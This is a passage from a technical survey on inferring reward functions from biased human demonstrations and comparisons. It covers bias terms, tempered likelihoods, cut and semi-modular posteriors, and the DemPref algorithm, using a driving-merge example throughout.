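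*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how far this problem extends when the bias can take any form. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward function into a policy. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows their whole policy.

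Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behavior. The driver could want nothing and merge fast by rote, do exactly what they want with every action, or want the opposite of everything they do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the person has the opposite reward function and pursues it as badly as possible.

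Armstrong and Mindermann argue less formally that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it must describe human biases in detail. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that it cannot get from observation. A model with one constant b rules out nearly all the strange planners, but it does not settle the merging example.

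Intervening can help detect some biases. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. If the user misperceives outcomes in a fixed way, their actions look exactly like those of an unbiased user with different payoffs. If the user discounts evidence against what they already believe, an observer can detect this by making one option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have abandoned it. This test can fail to detect a fixed misperception, which is closer to a constant b.

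### Known rewards and near-optimal behaviour

Calibration data is the most direct outside information, but data from one known reward is not enough to separate b from β. In the earlier calibration example, 12 of the driver's 20 demonstrations were cautious. A β of 1 with a bias b of 0.6 towards fast merges fits that result as well as a β of 0.4 with no bias. If we then reward fast merges instead and the driver makes 17 of 20 fast, only a β of about 1.1 with a b of about 0.7 fits both sets.

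Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner instead of a single number. They used a neural network that could represent many biases, and assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards of other tasks. Another had no known rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. It started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

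They tested both versions on gridworlds with 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones. They measured how much of the achievable reward an agent would earn by planning with the inferred reward function. The version with known rewards averaged 89.5%, and the version with the assumption of near-optimality averaged 86.4%. The same kind of network averaged 79.7% with an assumption of Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% with an assumption of perfect rationality.

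Without the near-optimal start, the result fell to 2.6%, yet this version predicted the demonstrators' moves better. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of moves in new gridworlds correctly, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The network had found combinations of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour well but had little to do with what the demonstrator wanted, the failure that Armstrong and Mindermann's result predicts.

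Shah and colleagues also found that an exact planner that assumed the demonstrator was optimal recovered 98.1% of the reward when that was true, compared with about 87% for the more flexible learned planners. The exact planner also did better than both learned planners on every biased demonstrator that acted without noise. When the demonstrators acted with noise, it could fail badly, and in two cases it recovered less than 10% of the reward.

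In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They report near-perfect results on the same gridworld benchmark. In a simulated robot task, the demonstrations consistently circled the wrong place. Robots trained on the inferred rewards still closed 93% of the distance to the goal, compared with 96% for those trained on the true rewards.

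That result used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the robots closed only 50% of the distance. Schwarzer and colleagues also require new demonstrations to come from the same kind of behaviour as the training data. Programs generated all the demonstrations in both studies, so neither tests whether real people's biases stay the same from tasks with known rewards to tasks with unknown ones.

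A learner that knows the demonstrator's bias can sometimes learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one. In *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers approached a gap between two cars, and each driver had one of four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. A learner that knew their planning horizon gained about half the information needed to identify the reward.

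A constant b doesn't have this advantage in the merging example. It makes fast merges likely under both rewards, so even when b is known, each demonstration carries less than half as much information as an unbiased one.

In the simulations, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality, which could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. An inaccurate guess at b can help in the same way. If the true bias in the driver's demonstrations is 2 but the designer guesses 1, the probability of "fast" is 35%, which is too high but still correctly below one half.

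### Reference points and trusted sources

Ferrara and colleagues use the language model before preference training as their source of outside information. They added signatures with gender-coded and race-coded first names to a set of answers, then simulated 60 annotators who on average favoured some names. The original model used both groups of names about equally often. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from about 50% to 96%. With bias terms, the smaller of the two models tested ended at about 55%. Across both models and both attributes, the bias terms removed 81% to 95% of the shift. The test favoured the method because the simulated annotators followed the formula that the learner assumed.

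Ferrara and colleagues also used comparisons from 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO made the two models' answers 96 and 68 tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word), and the bias terms removed about half of the increase. This result is harder to call a success, because longer answers are sometimes better and nobody knows the correct length. By default, the method treats the original model's behavior as neutral. A designer can set a target rate instead, but they acknowledge that the annotators' comparisons cannot justify either choice.

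Position bias is easier to identify because the designer can swap the order of two answers without changing their content. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons are enough to determine a judge's preference for the first answer, but not how much of an apparent preference for long answers reflects their quality. The driver's bias is like length bias, because nobody can make a fast merge cautious without changing something else about it.

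Another option is to trust one source and measure the others against it. *DIAL* (2026) measures AI judges against a limited number of human comparisons. Transport economists have long combined revealed preferences (what travellers chose) with stated preferences (what they say they would choose). Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, used both to predict how travellers would respond to changes in service.

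In these models, an option can have a constant that raises or lowers its value regardless of its price or travel time, and a separate scale plays the role of β. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes studies that use revealed choices to correct both the constants and the scale estimated from stated choices. It reports that these joint models often give more accurate estimates than stated choices alone. Their main limitation is that revealed choices are often unavailable, especially for new products.

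Economists trust revealed choices because they usually want to predict what people will do, but a reward learner needs to know what people want. In the simulator study by Basu and colleagues, participants generally preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, so treating demonstrations as the unbiased source could teach the car a driver's habits instead of the style the driver prefers.

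Few, if any, reward learners fit separate bias terms for demonstrations and comparisons. *MAVRL* names adjustable parameters for the noise in comparisons, the boundaries between rating levels and the timing of stops, but none that biases demonstrations towards one kind of behaviour. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) comes closer because it uses different offsets for a judge's comparisons and its citations, but neither feedback type includes demonstrations.

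Adding a bias term where none is needed can also reduce accuracy. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that, with an unbiased simulated judge, the ordinary model identified 86% of the best items and the model with bias terms only 79%, even though a prior kept those terms close to zero.

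## Tempered likelihoods and cut posteriors for a distrusted source

A designer can write down a bias term only if they know which way a source errs, but often they know only that their model of the source is poor. Statisticians face the same problem when they combine datasets of unequal quality, and two of their tools need no description of the error. Tempering weakens all the evidence from the suspect source, while cutting stops that evidence from influencing chosen parameters.

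### The tempered likelihood

A tempered likelihood is an ordinary likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies it by the prior and rescales as usual, and statisticians call the result a power posterior. If the designer distrusts only the demonstrations, it is

P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(demonstrations | r)^η × P(comparisons | r) × P(r).

In the merging example, with both β values at 1, each demonstration adds η instead of 1 to the log odds for "fast", so the total is 6η − 4. At η = 0 the demonstrations have no effect, and the probability of "fast" is 2%. The two rewards are equally likely at η = 2/3, and at η = 1 the probability of "fast" returns to 88%.

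*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows that tempering amounts to counting each observation a fractional number of times. At η = 0.5, six demonstrations count as three. This suits a source whose observations partly repeat each other. The paper's example is an image classifier that trains on K altered copies of each picture. If the copies were identical, treating them as independent would raise the likelihood to the power K without adding any information, and a power of 1/K would correct this. Similarly, if all six fast merges come from one habit and carry no more information than one merge, η should be 1/6, which gives "fast" 5%.

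However, a fixed η does not cap a source's influence. With six hundred demonstrations and four hundred comparisons, the log odds of "fast" are 600η − 400, so the learner is practically certain of "fast" at η = 0.7 and of "cautious" at η = 0.6.

### Why tempering differs from lowering β

Setting β_D to 0.5 gives "fast" 27%, and so does tempering the demonstrations with η = 0.5. The results match only because "fast" and "cautious" are mirror images of each other. For a general choice c, the two likelihoods are

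tempered: exp(ηβ · r(ψ(c))) / [Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))]^η

lower β: exp(ηβ · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(ηβ · r(ψ(c′))).

The numerators are identical, but the denominators differ because only lowering β recalculates the normalising constant, which makes the options' probabilities add up to one. This constant is the same under "fast" and "cautious", so it cancels when the learner compares them.

It doesn't cancel against a third hypothesis, "indifferent", under which both merges are worth the same and the driver picks each half the time. With β at 1, a fast merge has a probability of 0.731 under "fast" and 0.5 under "indifferent", a ratio of 1.46. Tempering with η = 0.5 takes the square root of that ratio, 1.21. Lowering β to 0.5 instead changes the probability under "fast" to 0.622, for a ratio of 1.24. After six fast merges, the ratio is 3.1 with tempering and 3.7 with the lower β.

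The gap is much wider for a reliable driver. With β at 5, halving η reduces the ratio per demonstration from 1.99 to 1.41, but halving β reduces it only to 1.85, because a driver with a β of 2.5 still picks the better merge 92% of the time. Six demonstrations then favour "fast" over "indifferent" by about 8 to 1 with tempering and 40 to 1 with the lower β.

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) points out that attempts to explain tempering as a change in the model of the data make the same mistake of ignoring that the normalising constant depends on the parameters. Tempering does match a change in the model for Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, where it is the same as assuming a larger variance, as *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) sets out for regression. A designer who models ratings as the true reward plus such noise can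 therefore use either method. For comparisons and demonstrations, the two methods differ, so the designer has to choose between them.

β describes how the driver chooses, so calibration data can measure it. η describes how far the learner should rely on the model. The tempered probabilities of a fast and a cautious merge under "fast" add up to 1.37, so they do not describe any possible driver. Nor can the learner find η by making the data as probable as possible, because any probability below 1 increases when the power decreases, and the best-fitting η would always be 0. Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, stress that η corrects Bayesian inference from outside and needs an external criterion, such as accuracy on new data.

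### The cut posterior

Tempering the demonstrations weakens them as evidence about everything, including the driver's bias. A cut posterior is more selective. It applies when the model has two parts, which statisticians call modules. In the merging example, the trusted module contains the comparisons, which depend on the reward r. The suspect module contains the demonstrations, which depend on r and on a parameter of their own, the bias b. The two posteriors are

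full: P(r | comparisons, demonstrations) × P(b | demonstrations, r)

cut: P(r | comparisons) × P(b | demonstrations, r).

The learner infers the reward from the comparisons alone, then uses the demonstrations to estimate the bias for each possible reward. Its uncertainty about the reward carries over to the bias, but the demonstrations don't affect what it infers about the reward. The cut removes the probability of the demonstrations given r, averaged over b. Statisticians call this term "feedback", which is unrelated to human feedback, and *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) reviews methods for removing it under the name "cutting feedback".

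Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, illustrate the need for a cut with a study of human papillomavirus (HPV) and cervical cancer in 13 countries. One module uses surveys of women to estimate each country's rate of high-risk HPV infection, and a second relates those rates to cancer cases through a formula that fits poorly. In the full posterior, the estimated infection rates shift to make the cancer formula fit better, whereas the cut posterior estimates them from the surveys alone. A reward learner with a poor model of demonstrations may likewise distort the reward to make the demonstrations look sensible.

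Suppose the bias b towards fast merges in the demonstrations is either 0 or 2, with equal prior probability. The cut learner gives "fast" a probability of 2%, as the comparisons imply. Given the demonstrations, a bias of 2 has probability 99.8% if "cautious" is true and 83% if "fast" is true. Overall, the cut learner assigns a probability of more than 99% to the driver being biased. The full posterior gives "fast" 10%, because six fast merges are still somewhat more likely if the driver wants to merge fast.

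### Semi-modular inference in two stages

A complete cut may discard useful information. Carmona and Nicholls therefore propose semi-modular inference, a two-stage method that defines a family of posteriors from the cut posterior at η = 0 to the full posterior at η = 1.

In the first stage, the learner computes a power posterior over the reward and a temporary copy of the bias, using the full likelihood of the comparisons and raising the likelihood of the demonstrations to the power η. It keeps the resulting belief about the reward and discards the temporary bias. In the second stage, it estimates the bias again for each possible reward, this time using the full likelihood of the demonstrations.

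With η = 0.5 and the two possible biases above, the first stage gives "fast" a probability of 5%, between the cut posterior's 2% and the full posterior's 10%. If "cautious" is true, the temporary estimate gives a 95% probability that the bias is 2. The second stage restores this to 99.8%, because the designer wanted to limit how much the demonstrations affected the reward estimate and had no reason to weaken them as evidence about the bias.

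In larger problems the learner cannot list every possibility, so it draws samples. Carmona and Nicholls draw many values of the shared parameter from the first-stage posterior. For each value, they run a short random search over the suspect module's parameter and keep only the final result. They estimate that this typically takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary Bayesian sampling. They also prove that for a fixed η the answer is the same whether the data arrive all at once or in batches, which is useful for a learner that receives feedback over months.

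The second stage never changes the belief about the shared parameter. If the designer wants only the reward, the learner can stop after the first stage, and semi-modular inference then reduces to tempering the suspect source. With no bias term in the model, the log odds are again 6η − 4. The second stage matters when the designer also wants to know how the driver errs or to predict what the driver will do.

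### Bias against variance

Carmona and Nicholls illustrate the drawback of cutting with a simulation. The learner estimates a mean from 25 unbiased measurements with a standard deviation of 2 and 50 biased measurements with a standard deviation of 1, all shifted by 1. Its prior allows for a shift but favors small ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A cut learner uses only the 25 unbiased measurements, so its expected squared error is 4/25, or 0.16. The full posterior gives the shifted measurements 37% of the weight. This reduces the variance to 0.07 but adds a squared bias of 0.14, for a total of about 0.20. The best weight, about 14%, would bring the error down to 0.14.

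Reaching that weight requires an η of only about 0.03. An η of 0.5 reduces the weight from 37% to just 36%, so η is not the share of influence that a source keeps. The weight barely changes because the 50 measurements already determine their average precisely, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the prior on the shift.

In 1,000 simulated datasets, semi-modular inference with the best η for each dataset had a smaller error than the cut posterior in 46% of cases and almost never a larger one. The cut posterior had a smaller error than the full posterior in 62% of cases. Carmona and Nicholls could compare each η's results with the truth because they simulated the data, which a designer normally cannot do with real data.

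Frazier and Nott prove that if the suspect module is badly wrong, the cut posterior converges on the true value of the shared parameter as data accumulate, while the full posterior converges on a false one. They also study errors that shrink as the sample grows, so that standard tests cannot reliably detect them. With such errors, the full posterior's estimate of the shared parameter has a bias of unknown size. The cut posterior's estimate has no bias in large samples, but its variance is at least as large as the full posterior's.

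Their answer is a weighted average of the two posteriors. For a single parameter of interest, the weight on the full posterior is

ω = (variance_cut − variance_full) / (mean_cut − mean_full)²,

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the full posterior is much more precise and has a similar mean, ω is large. If the means are far apart compared with the precision gained, ω is close to 0 and the learner relies on the cut posterior.

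Frazier and Nott prove that, under certain conditions, a general version of this mixture has an expected loss no higher than that of the cut posterior, however large the bias is within their small-error setting. The conditions are easier to meet when there are many parameters or when cutting loses a lot of precision. For one loss function that they analyse exactly, the result requires more than two parameters. The proof does not cover a choice between two candidate rewards, such as the one in the merging example.

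They also simulated 100 groups of measurements in which one group had an unusual average, which distorted the full posterior's estimate of the spread within that group. The outlier became less extreme as the number of measurements per group increased. The table gives the expected squared error, multiplied by 100:

| Measurements per group | Full posterior | Cut posterior | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
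| 5 (extreme outlier) | 8,679 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 (milder outlier) | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Cutting does little harm when the outlier is mild and prevents a disaster when it is extreme, which favours cutting if the designer has no idea how bad a source is. Also, when the suspect module is even slightly wrong, only the fully cut posterior gives intervals for the shared parameter that contain the true value as often as they should. For a robot that uses its uncertainty to decide whether to act, this may matter more than a slightly better average estimate.

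### Choosing η

Carmona and Nicholls try a grid of η values and keep the one that best predicts new data, measured by the expected log probability that the posterior gives to a new observation. Since the true distribution is unknown, they estimate this score by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data, or with WAIC, a formula that takes less computation.

They apply this to a study of farming around the first cities of Mesopotamia. One hypothesis is that as cities grew, farmers spread over more land and used less manure on each field. The trusted module relates the nitrogen in ancient and modern grain to manure, but the manure level is missing for about half the observations. The suspect module relates manure to settlement size and helps fill in the missing levels.

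With a complete cut, the odds that manure use declined with settlement size are 5.5 to 1. At η = 0.82, the best value for prediction, the odds are 117 to 1. Carmona and Nicholls explain that the cut leaves the missing manure levels noisier, which pulls the estimated effect of settlement size towards zero.

Frazier and Nott analysed the same data with their own rule for choosing the weight ω. It gave ω = 0, a complete cut, when they targeted the effect of settlement size, and values from 0.2 to 1 when they targeted other parameters of the same module. Two defensible rules therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the evidence for the hypothesis is moderate or very strong, and neither analysis had a known answer to check against.

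The result also depends on which data the learner should predict. In the HPV study, Carmona and Nicholls found that the cut posterior was best at predicting the surveys and the full posterior was best at predicting cancer cases. The merging example has the same problem. At η = 0, the learner gives the next comparison a 72% chance of favouring caution and the next demonstration a 28% chance of being fast. At η = 1, the figures are 32% and 68%. If the driver keeps favouring caution in comparisons and driving fast in demonstrations, the cut will predict the comparisons better and full weight will predict the demonstrations better, so a designer who chooses which to predict is in effect choosing which source to trust.

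Another way to choose η is to check whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data, as *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) proposes. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between values of η in a standard Gaussian linear model. According to *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024), tempering can make a misspecified model more robust in small to moderate samples. In large samples it has little effect on predictions, because the posterior from a single source concentrates on the same values regardless of η. When two sources conflict, however, η can determine which reward the learner ends up with.

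A learner that picks its own questions needs a value for η before it has any answers. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that very few methods for choosing η work without existing data.

### A person has to name the suspect

These methods assume that the analyst already knows which source to distrust. Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, explicitly assume that the modules have already been sorted into well-specified and misspecified ones. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, likewise assume high confidence in the first module and doubt about the second. In the merging example, the probability of "fast" is 2% if the analyst cuts the demonstrations and 99.8% if the analyst cuts the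 comparisons.

A statistical check can help decide whether a cut is necessary. Chakraborty, Nott and colleagues (2022), in *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference*, measure how far the belief about the shared parameter shifts when the suspect data are added to the trusted data. They compare this shift with those expected if the model were right. An unusually large shift suggests a cut.

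In the merging example, if the designer trusts the comparisons, six fast demonstrations move the belief as far as any six demonstrations could, and they have a probability of only 0.3% under the model. The four cautious comparisons are the most extreme result if the designer instead trusts the demonstrations, with a probability of 0.6%. The check therefore detects a conflict whichever source the designer trusts, but it can't be used to tell which source is wrong.

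The designer needs outside knowledge to decide which source to cut. Knowing that heavy traffic ruled out patient merges would be a reason to cut the demonstrations, while learning that the recorded clips made fast merges look more dangerous than they were would be a reason to cut the comparisons. If both sources are doubtful, the designer needs a method that discounts both.

### Uses in reward learning

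Few, if any, reward learners use a cut or semi-modular posterior to handle conflicting feedback. The closest relative is a weight in the training objective of Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. They fit a reward model by maximising

w₁ × (average log-likelihood of the demonstrations) + (average log-likelihood of the comparisons).

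Multiplying the demonstrations' log-likelihood by w₁ raises their likelihood to the power w₁, so w₁ tempers the demonstrations. At w₁ = 0, only the comparisons train the reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

Because the objective uses averages, setting w₁ to 1 does not give each demonstration full weight. With six demonstrations and four comparisons, η is two-thirds of w₁. "Fast" and "cautious" are therefore tied at w₁ = 1, and matching the full posterior's 88% requires w₁ = 1.5. Li and colleagues describe w₁ as reflecting the relative sizes of the two datasets, not the designer's trust in them.

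Other researchers temper feedback for reasons unrelated to conflict. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) tempers the likelihood of demonstrations, but not the prior, so that a random search moves more freely between candidate rewards. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) tempers with powers of at most one half to prove performance guarantees for algorithms, including some that learn from preferences.

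The evidence that partial cuts improve estimates therefore comes from simulations and from fields such as archaeology and epidemiology. Models in those fields have far fewer parameters than a neural reward model, and training a network usually produces a single best-fitting reward instead of a posterior. A designer could still imitate a cut by letting the demonstrations update a bias parameter but not the reward model. If several sources were suspect, each would need its own η. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) treats choosing these influence parameters as a continuous search over all of them at once, in models that join separate distributions into one.

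## Demonstrations as a prior that comparisons refine

Tempering and cutting both require someone to specify which source to distrust. Robotics researchers often use a simpler method. They collect demonstrations first, use them to set the learner's initial belief, and then refine that belief with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) introduced a well-known version called DemPref, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) extended it. Both papers argue that demonstrations give a rough idea of the whole task and that comparisons can then make that idea precise, although each choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information.

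### How DemPref updates its belief

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. The reward of a trajectory is ω · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features and ω their weights. The robot has to learn ω, which has a length of at most 1. After the demonstrations, its belief is

b₀(ω) ∝ P(ω) · exp(β_D · ω · Σ Φ(ξ_D)),

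where P(ω) is a uniform prior and the sum runs over the demonstrations. When the person gives answer qᵢ to question Qᵢ, the belief becomes

bᵢ₊₁(ω) ∝ P(qᵢ | Qᵢ, ω) · bᵢ(ω).

For two trajectories, the likelihood of the answer is the Bradley-Terry model with a β of 1.

The formula for b₀ leaves out the normalising constant of the demonstration likelihood, which generally depends on ω. The omission makes no difference in the merging example, because the constant is the same under "fast" and "cautious". But without the constant, the belief moves towards the features of the demonstrated trajectory whatever else the person could have done. Six fast merges would still count as evidence for "fast" even if dense traffic had ruled out patient merges.

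### Choosing questions and stopping

Planning the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so DemPref picks one question at a time. The 2019 version chose the question whose answer was expected to eliminate the most belief, a criterion called volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a useless question, showing the person two identical trajectories, scores as high on this criterion as any question can, because the robot cannot predict which one they will pick.

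They therefore recommend information gain, which *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) had already applied to comparisons:

information gain = H(q | Q, b) − E[H(q | Q, ω)].

H is entropy, measured in bits. The left term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the right term is how uncertain the person would be when answering, averaged over the robot's belief about ω. Comparing two identical trajectories scores 1 − 1 = 0. In the merging example, before any feedback and with β at 1, asking the driver to compare a fast merge with a cautious one scores 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. The same question would score 1 bit if the driver never made mistakes.

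The designer also sets a cost c(Q) for each question, for example for the person's time. The complete algorithm is:

1. Collect the demonstrations and compute b₀.
2. Find the question with the highest information gain minus cost.
3. If that value is negative, stop and return the current belief.
4. Otherwise ask the question, update the belief and go back to step 2.

In practice, the robot represents its belief with random samples of ω. For most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 candidate questions in advance, and the robot searched through them.

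The proof that the stopping rule is optimal relies on the claim that several questions together cannot yield more information than the sum of what each would yield alone. So if no single question yields enough information to be worth asking, no list of questions does either. The proof covers lists fixed in advance, but not a robot that uses one answer to find a much better follow-up question. In that case, a question that falls slightly short of being worth asking on its own can still be worth asking for the follow-up it leads to.

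### The theorem about order

Bıyık and colleagues also prove a theorem about when to collect demonstrations. It states that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information about ω as asking them before. Let D be the demonstrations, q_after the answers to questions chosen with knowledge of D, and q_before the answers to questions chosen without it. The proof is

I(ω; D) + I(ω; q_after | D) ≥ I(ω; D) + I(ω; q_before | D) = I(ω; q_before, D),

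where I is the expected information about ω. The equality is the chain rule: the total information from two sources is what one provides plus what the other adds to it. The inequality relies on the robot choosing its questions to be as informative as possible given D.

For one question, the inequality follows directly from how the robot chooses. For several questions it needs more, because the robot maximises the gain from each question separately and not from the whole sequence. A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose ω has eight weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and people never make mistakes. A demonstration reveals the signs of weights 7 and 8, and the robot can ask two of these three questions:

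| Question | Weights whose signs the answer reveals |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

If the robot asks its questions before the demonstration, it picks A, which reveals five signs, and then B, which reveals the other three, so it learns all eight. If the demonstration comes first, A and B each offer only three new signs, so the robot picks C, which offers four. Its remaining question then adds one, and it finishes with seven signs, one fewer than when it asks its questions first.

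The inequality holds for a robot that plans the best possible sequence, since that robot could always ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain has no such guarantee. It lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that a question's expected benefit can only shrink as answers come in. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) construct cases where a greedy learner that only needs to identify the right group of hypotheses asks far more questions than necessary, because some questions are useful only in combination. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) identify a condition on the noise under which greedy choices are close to optimal, and they give examples where greedy choices fail without it.

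The theorem's proof also works for any feedback the robot receives passively, followed by any feedback it can steer, so the result has little to do with demonstrations being rough and comparisons precise. If the robot could also choose which demonstrations to request, both sources would be active, and Bıyık and colleagues note that the best order might then depend on how informative and burdensome each is.

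### Order of collection and order of updating

Once the data are fixed, the order in which a Bayesian learner processes them makes no difference, because multiplying the same likelihoods gives the same result in any order. In the merging example, the log odds are 6 − 4 = 2 whether the learner starts with the demonstrations or the comparisons, so "fast" gets 88% either way. (A neural network trained on one source after the other can behave differently, because it may forget what it learned earlier.)

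The coefficient β_D therefore makes the demonstrations count for less, not the fact that they are called a prior. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to 0.02 in most experiments and used a β of 1 for comparisons. With these values, the six fast merges in the merging example add only 0.12 to the log odds, less than a single comparison, and the final probability of "fast" is 2%. With the same sequence but both coefficients set to 1, the probability would be the original 88%.

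The information in the theorem is also calculated under the assumed model, so demonstrations can count as informative even when they mislead the robot. If the driver merges fast out of habit, the demonstrations make the robot more certain of the wrong reward.

### The cost of misleading demonstrations

Suppose the driver wants caution, all six demonstrations are fast, and both coefficients are 1. If the driver always picks the cautious merge, six comparisons bring the robot back to even odds, and a seventh raises "cautious" to 73%. But a driver with a β of 1 picks the cautious merge only 73% of the time, so each answer shifts the log odds toward caution by an average of 0.46, and it would take about 13 comparisons to cancel the demonstrations.

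The robot may not ask that many, because it chooses its questions using the same mistaken belief. After six fast merges, it considers "fast" 99.8% likely, and the expected information gain from comparing a fast merge with a cautious one falls from 0.16 bits to 0.0016. If it is also undecided between two following distances that differ by one point of reward, comparing those still has an expected gain of 0.16 bits. The robot will therefore keep asking about following distance until it is about as sure of that as it is of "fast".

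The stopping rule can make this worse. If the robot asks a question only when it expects to gain more than 0.01 bits, and only the merging style is undecided, it stops before asking anything. The driver never gives the four contrary comparisons, so nobody discovers the conflict. With β_D at 0.02, the demonstrations would leave the probability of "fast" at 53%, and the robot would still ask.

Palan and colleagues propose a modification called iterated correction, which lets the person directly reject their own demonstration. The first question shows the demonstrated trajectory next to new ones, and each later question replaces it with whichever trajectory the person ranked highest in the previous question. In the merging example, the driver would choose between their own fast merge and the alternatives. They tested this in simulation with the best and worst of 100 generated demonstrations.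 Iterated correction helped more when the demonstration was poor. In a driving simulator, ten questions with iterated correction matched the result of about 20 ordinary questions when the demonstration was good, and of far more than 25 when it was poor.

More comparisons do not help if the robot's model leaves out a feature the person cares about. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tested DemPref with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and then ten comparisons. When the robot's model included only two of the three relevant features, its performance got worse as comparisons accumulated, because the robot interpreted them as feedback about those two.

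### Simulations

Palan and colleagues tested whether starting with demonstrations speeds up learning in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot arm. They measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true reward weights and the weights that were plausible given the feedback, where 1 is a perfect match. With one demonstration, the robot needed 10 comparisons to reach the alignment that took 30 comparisons without a demonstration in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching.

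Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one, and in the reaching task they were worse, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the robot arm, so additional ones concentrated the initial belief further from the true reward. A program generated these demonstrations by trying to maximise the true reward, so they contained no deliberate bias, but the additional ones still slowed learning from the comparisons.

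Bıyık and colleagues compared the two orders in four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions in each. One group of robots received a demonstration and then asked 15 questions. Another asked its 15 questions first, and the researchers added the demonstration to the belief afterwards. The two groups could therefore differ only in which questions they asked. Alignment was consistently higher when the demonstration came first, but the differences were small, particularly in the reaching task. Robots that never received the demonstration did much worse, especially after only a few questions.

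This modestly supports collecting demonstrations first, though the conditions were favourable. The demonstration was the best trajectory in the set according to the true reward, so it could not mislead the robot. Bıyık and colleagues used only one demonstration because adding more made the difference between the orders very small.

### Studies with people

Palan and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people trained a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each participant used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which participants gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers then tested both learned rewards in a slightly different set-up.

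Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for training a robot in future (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained about the roughly 45 seconds the robot took to generate each question. Many participants struggled with the keyboard. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

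The study shows that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations. No participant trained a robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show that the demonstration helped. It also did not test comparisons followed by demonstrations. Participants received explicit instructions about the goal, so the study did not test people whose demonstrations and judgements reflect different wishes.

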